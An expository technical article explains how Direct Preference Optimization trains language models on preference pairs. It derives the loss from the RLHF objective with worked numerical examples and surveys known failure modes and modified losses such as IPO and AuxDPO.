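# Direct Preference Optimization: how it trains language models on preference pairs, and what compute, data and model access it needs

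## Background: training language models on human preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler way to get the result developers were then getting from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI had credited for ChatGPT. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no clearly impactful model used DPO for several months, until practitioners found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Developers then used DPO or a variant of it to train Zephyr-Beta, released in October 2023, and later Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B.

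DPO starts from the same data and goal as RLHF, an older method, so most of the background needed to understand DPO comes from RLHF.

### Probabilities, gradients and imitation

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a figure from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

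π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. A 300-token answer in which each token has probability 0.5 has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have log-probabilities of −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, and the answer they form has a log-probability of −4.61.

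Training means changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. The developer defines a loss, a single number that is low when the model does what the developer wants. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer then moves all the weights a small step against the gradient and repeats this for many batches of data. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

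Pre-training, the first and longest phase, minimizes the negative log-probability of ordinary text. Llama 3 was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The resulting model continues documents, so it may not answer a question it is given. In Lambert's example, a model that has only been pre-trained is asked for the capital of France and may well continue with more questions about other capitals.

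Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model to answer prompts by using example answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but only the answer's tokens count towards it. Each training step makes the example answer more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 training prompts, with answers written by hired labellers, for this stage of training InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

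### Comparing answers instead of writing them

SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, which has two drawbacks. Someone has to write or obtain a good answer to every prompt, and the model never sees an example of what to avoid. Comparisons help with both. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and Lambert holds that this is true of AI judges as well as people. Rafailov and colleagues likewise say that researchers moved from demonstrations to preferences because such judgements are easier to collect.

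Each item of preference data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred (the chosen answer) and the other as dispreferred (the rejected answer). In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests acknowledging the delay politely and drafts a short note with an apology and a new submission date. The rejected answer begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time" and adds that professors will have to deal with it.

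A preference pair records which of two answers to a prompt the judge preferred, but not why, and usually not how strongly. Some labelling interfaces collect the strength of the preference on a scale of five or eight points, but training commonly reduces this to better or worse. The chosen answer may also be incorrect, since both answers can be wrong and the label then records only which one the judge found less bad.

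### From comparisons to scores

A training algorithm needs some assumption about how such choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which predates language models by many decades. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

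The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50, while a difference of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88, and 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change this probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this fact.

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived by imagining a judge who perceives each answer's score plus some random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the judge's choices have exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Real judgments are certainly noisy. OpenAI's labellers, whom the company had screened and trained, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had the same score gap and the labellers chose independently, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6.

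Because the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single number, it cannot represent a case where people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also treats disagreement between groups who want different things as noise. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to running such training, acknowledges that Bradley–Terry may not capture the complexity of human preference but defends it as a useful approximation, a view most of the field shares.

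Nobody observes the scores, so RLHF estimates them with a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model after SFT, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. For each preference pair, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This loss is the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the judge's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient with respect to the score difference is nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27), so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

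To collect such data quickly, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs predicted the choices of the labellers who produced their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other at a similar rate, so there was little room for the predictions to improve.

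### Reward, and a leash

After training a reward model, the next step is to train the policy to write answers that score as highly as possible. The reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data, so optimizing too hard eventually produces odd text that scores well but reads badly. This rise in score as quality falls is called over-optimization. The policy may also lose variety and produce only a few high-scoring answers.

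RLHF therefore penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the policy often writes answers that the reference model would rarely write.

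The RLHF objective combines the two:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The parameter β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, and a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. To illustrate the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half.

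| Policy's probability for the better answer | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, the best policy chooses the better answer with a probability of only 0.73, and always choosing it would score worse than not training at all. At β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect, and the best policy almost always chooses the better answer.

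### The three stages of RLHF with PPO

InstructGPT set the pattern that others copied, with three training stages that each used their own data. First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors.

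That last stage needs reinforcement learning because the expected reward depends on text that the policy itself samples token by token, and gradients can't pass through the sampling step. The algorithm has to learn by trial and error instead. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), one round of which works roughly as follows.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a score.
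3. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty at every token where the policy has drifted.
4. A value model estimates, at each token, how much reward was still to be expected from there. The difference between what came and what the value model predicted is the advantage of that token.
5. The optimizer raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. PPO limits the step: once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to the update.
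6. A second loss trains the value model to predict better, and the cycle starts again with fresh answers.

So the procedure uses four models. The policy and the value model change during training, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen. The models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even with their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model at the full size could be unstable.

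Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### What DPO set out to remove

Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure" that trains several language models, generates text throughout training and requires a great deal of computation. Yet the information about what people prefer enters only once, through the preference pairs. They showed that one can fit the policy to those pairs directly, using a loss much like the reward model's, but with a score calculated from the policy's own probabilities relative to the reference model's. This removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling of answers during training, leaving only the policy,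 the reference model and a fixed file of preference pairs.

Lambert considers DPO's most important effect to be that it let people without a large laboratory's infrastructure experiment with preference training. He also reports that reinforcement learning methods still prevail at the leading laboratories, although they are harder to run. By 2026 preference training was one stage among several, and developers were spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning with rewards based on things a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

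DPO changes a model's weights, so whether someone can use it depends on what access the developer provides. The developer of an open-weight model such as Llama 3 publishes the weights as files. Anyone with suitable hardware can load them, compute the probability of any given text, take a gradient and save the altered model. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive answers. Customers can't alter the model through an API that offers only inference, but some providers also sell training as a service.

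DPO is commonly said to need substantial computing power and high-quality preference data, and to be impractical for models reached only through an API. Each claim has some basis. DPO uses two models where PPO uses four, but it still updates a language model alongside a frozen copy. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model to judge new answers from the policy, so a mislabelled pair directly trains the policy toward the worse answer. Someone who can't change the model's weights also can't apply DPO's gradient updates.

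## The DPO loss, derived step by step

PPO searches by trial and error for the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective, but for any fixed reward function, an exact formula also gives the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to give the reward for which a given policy would be best. They then substituted this reward into the loss normally used to train a reward model.

### The best policy for a given reward

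Take a single prompt x. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y, π(y | x) for the policy's probability of writing it, and πref(y | x) for the reference model's probability. The RLHF objective is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimize, the average of

log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β

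Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

log [π(y | x) / (πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the values in the denominator need not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over every possible answer y

Dividing by this sum gives a proper distribution:

π⋆(y | x) = πref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

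The quantity to minimize is now KL(π, π⋆) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, so changing the policy doesn't affect it. The KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π⋆. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

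Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Log of optimal / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. That policy scores 1.03 on the RLHF objective. Leaving the reference model unchanged would score 0.70, and always answering C would score 0.39, because the KL penalty would exceed the extra reward.

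At β = 10 the optimal probabilities would be 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, and at β = 0.1 the policy would answer C more than 99.99% of the time.

### Why the formula is hard to use directly

For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and each would need a probability and a reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation. Earlier researchers knew the formula for π⋆, but this sum made it hard to use.

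Their way round the problem was to solve for the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π⋆(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the three-answer case, log Z is 1.03, and adding it to the last column of the table gives the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Someone who had the two sets of probabilities but not Z couldn't recover the rewards, but could recover the differences between them, because subtracting one log-ratio from another cancels log Z. For example, C's reward is higher than B's by 0.97 − (−0.03) = 1.

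Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Substituting the expression for r into it gives

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ( β log [π⋆(chosen | x) / πref(chosen | x)] − β log [π⋆(rejected | x) / πref(rejected | x)] )

The term β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This requires both answers to belong to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts would have different values of Z, and the intractable sums would stay in the formula.

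The last step replaces π⋆, which nobody has, with the policy π that the developer is training. The developer then looks for weights that make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. As with the reward model, this means minimizing the negative log-probability of each choice, averaged over all the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen | x) / πref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / πref(rejected | x)] )

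This is the DPO loss. It is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, β log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)], in place of the reward. The implicit reward is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less probable. The loss is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

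Z(x) also cancels for rankings of more than two answers. Rafailov and colleagues show this by deriving a version of the loss for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings.

### One preference pair, worked through

Take β = 0.1 and a pair on which training has already made some progress.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's log-probability | −40 | −38 |
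| Policy's log-probability | −38 | −42 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | 2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward (log-ratio × 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is 0.65, and the negative log of that is 0.44. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so for every pair both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69.

The reference model gave the rejected answer about 7 times the probability of the chosen one. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 55 times the probability of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the change from the first ratio to the second. If the policy's log-probabilities were instead −39.5 for the chosen answer and −38.5 for the rejected one, the margin would still be positive (0.1), but the rejected answer would be 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical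 Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, stress that when DPO ranks a pair correctly, the policy has shifted towards the chosen answer, but that answer need not be the more likely of the two.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, a method from about the same time as DPO. The ranking term in SLiC-HF compares the policy's log-probabilities for the two answers without using a reference model. This term falls to zero once the chosen answer leads by a fixed amount, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, for as long as the margin grows.

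### The gradient

Differentiating the loss for one pair with respect to the policy's weights gives

gradient = −β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

Here r̂ stands for the implicit reward, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the log-probability of answer y fastest. The optimizer steps against the gradient, so the minus sign at the front turns into a plus, and the three parts of the formula have these effects:

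- ∇ log π(chosen | x) pushes the chosen answer's probability up. On its own it would be ordinary SFT on that answer.
- −∇ log π(rejected | x) pushes the rejected answer's probability down.
- σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the pair pushes. It equals the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the judge having chosen the other way.

| Margin | Loss | Weight |
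|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.6 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A pair that the implicit rewards rank badly wrong therefore gets about seven times the weight of one they rank comfortably right. Without the weight, a pair would keep pushing its rejected answer down at full strength however improbable that answer had become. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it can make the language model degenerate. The weight can't distinguish a pair that the policy has yet to learn from one that the judge labelled wrongly, so both get a strong push. (The appendix of their paper prints the weight with its two arguments swapped. The version in its main text, used here, is the correct one.)

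β appears twice in the gradient, once in front and once inside the implicit rewards, and the second matters more for where training ends up. Suppose judges prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. To match that rate, the policy needs a margin of 1, so the two log-ratios have to differ by 1/β. That is a difference of 10 at β = 0.1 and only 2 at β = 0.5. A lower β thus asks for a bigger departure from the reference model to express the same preference. A difference of 10 sounds enormous, but spread over a 200-token answer it comes to 0.05 per token, enough to raise a token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.53. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts.

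### From preference pairs to a trained model

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with a model that has been through SFT.
2. Sample two or more answers from it for each prompt, and have a judge mark the better one in each pair. In one of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and formed six pairs from each set, with a sentiment classifier as the judge. A developer can also take an existing file of pairs.
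3. Make two copies of the SFT model. Freeze one as the reference model and train the other as the policy.
4. For each pair in a batch, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the chosen answer, and do the same for the rejected answer, under both models.
5. Compute the implicit rewards, the margin and the loss.
6. Update the policy's weights by one small step against the gradient, leaving the reference model alone.
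7. Repeat for the remaining batches, then discard the reference model and keep the policy.

The appendix to the DPO paper implements the loss in under ten lines of code. The paper's default settings are a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1e-6, with the learning rate increasing gradually to that value over the first 150 steps.

Step 1 matters because the reference model should ideally be the model that wrote the answers in the preference pairs, and with public datasets it often isn't. For example, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with 170,000 dialogues, contains answers from a language model that Rafailov and colleagues could not identify. They therefore fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which had only been pre-trained, on the chosen answers before starting DPO. This brings the reference model closer to the distribution that produced the data.

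The formula for π⋆ suggests another reason to run SFT before DPO. DPO reweights the answers the reference model already gives. If the reference model almost never writes the desired kind of answer, the factor exp(r/β) has to be huge to make such answers common, and if it gives them zero probability, no reward can raise it. SFT first makes good answers reasonably likely, and DPO then shifts probability among them.

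### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of the form β log (π/πref), the only form DPO allows, can represent any reward function up to equivalence. Two reward functions are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the answers A, B and C to a prompt are equivalent to rewards of 5, 6 and 7. Equivalent rewards give the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy, because the constant difference cancels when the formula for π⋆ divides by Z(x).

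By the DPO paper's theorem, each family of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one member of the form β log (π/πref), provided that β is above zero and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. In the three-answer example, that member is −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. So a DPO policy free to take any form can represent every preference pattern that a reward model can. Minimizing the DPO loss then gives the same policy as fitting the best possible reward model and solving the RLHF objective for it exactly.

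DPO produces the policy people would want from RLHF only if their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the language model can represent the optimal policy, the data cover the answers that matter, and training finds the minimum of the loss. Real training runs don't fully meet these conditions.

### If preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference rates for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score difference is about 1. The difference between A and C is then about 2, so the model requires judges to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences still rank A above B and B above C.

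Combining different people's judgments can violate the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions more severely. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people each rank three answers consistently but in different orders. Two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If the dataset contains each comparison equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reference model already minimizes the DPO loss. The average loss stays at 0.69, although a model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.64.

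Wills and colleagues measure this kind of error with a quantity they call triangle-curl. For three answers, they add the log-odds that judges prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Under Bradley–Terry the sum is always zero, since the scores cancel. Triangle-curl is the average square of that sum over random triples of answers. They prove that it limits how low the DPO loss can go. A larger network can reduce error from limited capacity, but the error from triangle-curl remains. They leave a method for estimating triangle-curl from real preference data to future work, so how much it affects DPO in practice is still unclear.

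RLHF with an ordinary reward model has the same weakness. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy even when preferences violate Bradley–Terry, as long as some set of finite scores minimizes the reward model's loss. In that case, both methods optimize for the best-fitting scores, but those scores don't accurately describe what people prefer.

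### Deterministic preferences, and the IPO loss

The condition that scores are finite often fails, for example when judges always prefer one answer to another. Bradley–Terry can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite score difference, and plugging that into the formula for π⋆ gives the worse answer a probability of zero. This happens for any β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect on the solution.

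Few real preferences are that one-sided, but a small sample can make them look so. If 80% of people would prefer an answer and the dataset records one person's choice, the observed rate is either 100% or 0%. This is the usual case for DPO, because most preference datasets hold a single label for each pair. Even with three independent judges, there is about a 50% chance that all three pick the more popular answer.

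Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top answer at every strength of regularization they tried. They also found that DPO drives an answer's probability to zero if the answer never wins a comparison. In a large dataset, many answers appear only once, so this would affect many of them.

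"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF overfits less than DPO because developers regularize the reward model, which stops it from fitting infinite score differences. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The Bradley–Terry approach in effect rewards the log-odds of winning a comparison, which grow without limit. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO instead rewards the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1. For a preference pair the loss is, up to a constant factor,

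IPO loss = ( log [π(chosen | x) / πref(chosen | x)] − log [π(rejected | x) / πref(rejected | x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

The parameter τ plays the role of β. IPO's loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 1/(2τ), and it rises if the gap grows further. In the pair above, the gap was 2 − (−4) = 6. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would pull the two log-ratios slightly closer together, while DPO would keep pushing them apart.

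If there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and judges always prefer the same one, then the optimal probability of the preferred answer is as follows.

| Regularization strength (β or τ) | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers, and left language models to later work. In a real run, a developer also stops after a limited number of small steps, long before any probability reaches zero, so early stopping prevents much of the drift from the reference model that β is meant to prevent in the theory.

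Labels that appear deterministic also help explain a stronger claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026). Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer 7.4 times the probability of the chosen one, the reward difference is 1, and β is 1. The optimal RLHF policy will still write the rejected answer 2.7 times as often as the chosen one, because the reward is too small to overcome the reference model's bias. According to the paper's theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the optimal RLHF policy never favors the rejected answer for any pair in the dataset. The "only if" seems too strong. Given the true preference probabilities, the policy that exactly minimizes the DPO loss keeps the same bias, as the result from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues implies. With one label for each pair, however, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the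 two methods do lead toward different policies.

### If the policy can't express the optimum

The proof of equivalence assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any answer, independently of all the others. A language model has billions of weights, but there are vastly more possible prompts and answers, so changing the weights to raise one answer's probability also changes many others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, from the implicit rewards the policy can express, DPO picks the one whose predicted preferences come closest to the true ones, counting each comparison as often as it appears in the data. If the policy can't express the true reward however much data it gets, the model is "misspecified" in the statistical sense, and the reward DPO picks depends on which pairs the developer collected.

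The example has three answers, D, E and F, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ) for D, exp(−θ) for E and 1 for F. Raising D's probability therefore always lowers E's. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each answer a probability of one third and earns an average reward of 1.

Suppose β = 1 and, as an extreme case, the dataset compares only D with F. Judges prefer D 73% of the time, and DPO matches this rate exactly by setting θ to 1. The policy then gives D a probability of 0.67, F 0.24 and E, the best answer, only 0.09, and the average reward falls to 0.85. If the dataset had compared only D with E, DPO would have set θ to −0.5, raising E's probability to 0.51 and the average reward to 1.20.

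In the original example, the judges compare every pair, but they compare D with F much more often. The data are unlimited and error-free, every answer has a good chance of appearing, and training finds the exact minimum, yet DPO still makes the policy worse than it was at the start. A separate reward model would learn all three rewards correctly from the same data, and RLHF using that model could not lower the average reward. The reference model has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the objective must have at least as high an average reward.

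A policy with one adjustable number is an extreme case, and the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in large language models. Gopalan and colleagues provide some evidence from tests of a modified loss, AuxDPO. It adds a trainable number for each answer in the dataset to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty limits these numbers to changes that wouldn't alter the RLHF solution. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when they trained on MMLU-Pro questions, with 47% for DPO and 52% for AuxDPO. These gains fit the theory, though the added numbers might also help in other ways, such as by absorbing errors in the labels.

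### If the data miss important answers

The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of answers in the dataset. If there are three possible answers and the pairs compare only the first two, the loss fixes the ratio between those two answers' probabilities but does not constrain the third answer's probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the IPO loss has infinitely many solutions in this situation.

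Zeng and colleagues give a more extreme example of what DPO allows. There are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. Any policy that never writes the second answer but sometimes writes the first minimizes the DPO loss, so the policy could give 90% of its probability to the third answer, which no judge has seen and the reference model never produces. RLHF rules this out because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy actually writes, and the penalty is infinite if the policy ever writes an answer that the reference model never would.

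The difference is less clear-cut when the reference model gives every answer some probability. A reward model also has to estimate the value of answers it has no data on, and its estimates can be wrong. But RLHF still penalizes the policy for drifting towards those answers, while the DPO loss has no such penalty. The solution DPO reaches, out of many possible ones, therefore depends on how the network generalizes from its training pairs. Zeng and colleagues advise against using DPO when the dataset covers the possible answers poorly.

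Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) state in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that existing guarantees for DPO require data covering the answers of every policy under consideration, including bad ones. They propose an alternative called PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the dataset and combines them pessimistically, favouring answers the policies agree on. PEPO's guarantee requires coverage of only a single policy, but they prove this only for a setting where the policy can set each probability separately. For DPO, coverage alone isn't enough. In the example with D, E and F, the reference model gave every answer a probability of one third, and the result still depended on how often each comparison appeared.

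### If training doesn't reach the minimum

The equivalence theorem describes the policy that minimizes the loss, but an optimizer takes a limited number of steps on a limited number of pairs and stops at a different policy. Wills and colleagues bound the gap between the final loss and the best achievable loss by the sum of the errors from violations of Bradley–Terry, limited capacity, the finite dataset and incomplete optimization.

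They also relate the loss to a more concrete measure, the share of comparisons in which training has shifted the policy towards the answer a judge prefers. This share is below its maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For example, if the loss on new pairs is 0.02 above the best achievable, the share is at most 20 percentage points below its maximum. The bound is fairly loose, so a loss close to the minimum doesn't ensure that the policy has shifted the right way on almost every pair.

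Training closer to the minimum does not always help, because with one label for each pair the exact minimum is the degenerate policy that IPO was designed to avoid. A low loss also does not show whether the chosen answer became more probable. In the worked pair, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose from −40 to −38 and that of the rejected answer fell from −38 to −42. If they had instead fallen to −41 and −45, the margin would still be 0.6 and the loss 0.44, but the chosen answer would be less probable than before training.

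## How DPO training goes wrong, and the modified losses that respond

Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, policies that behave very differently can have the same loss. In the example above, the reference model's log-probabilities were −40 for the chosen answer and −38 for the rejected one. A policy that assigns them −45 and −49 has the same loss as the one that assigns them −38 and −42. But the first policy makes the chosen answer about 148 times less likely than before training, and the rejected one about 60,000 times less likely.

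The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers must have gained what these two lost. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the probability of chosen answers while the loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

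### Why chosen answers lose probability

A DPO step can lower the score of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. All answers share the same weights, so lowering the rejected answer's score also lowers the scores of answers that resemble it, and the chosen answer may resemble it closely. If the policy could adjust each answer's score separately, a DPO step would always raise the chosen answer's score.

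Razin and colleagues showed that displacement happens even without the factors researchers had blamed for it, which were limited model capacity, long answers and large datasets, or the SFT stage. They trained on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it, and the chosen and rejected answers were each a single token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

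| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a space before it |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |

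The displacement in the last row is benign because the output still expresses agreement, only with a different spelling. In the other rows, part of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened with the IPO loss and with models that had not gone through SFT.

The cause is how a language model scores tokens. Its last layer stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and the network turns the text so far into another vector, the hidden state. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two tokens have in common, such as their negative meaning, and tokens whose vectors point in the remaining direction gain probability.

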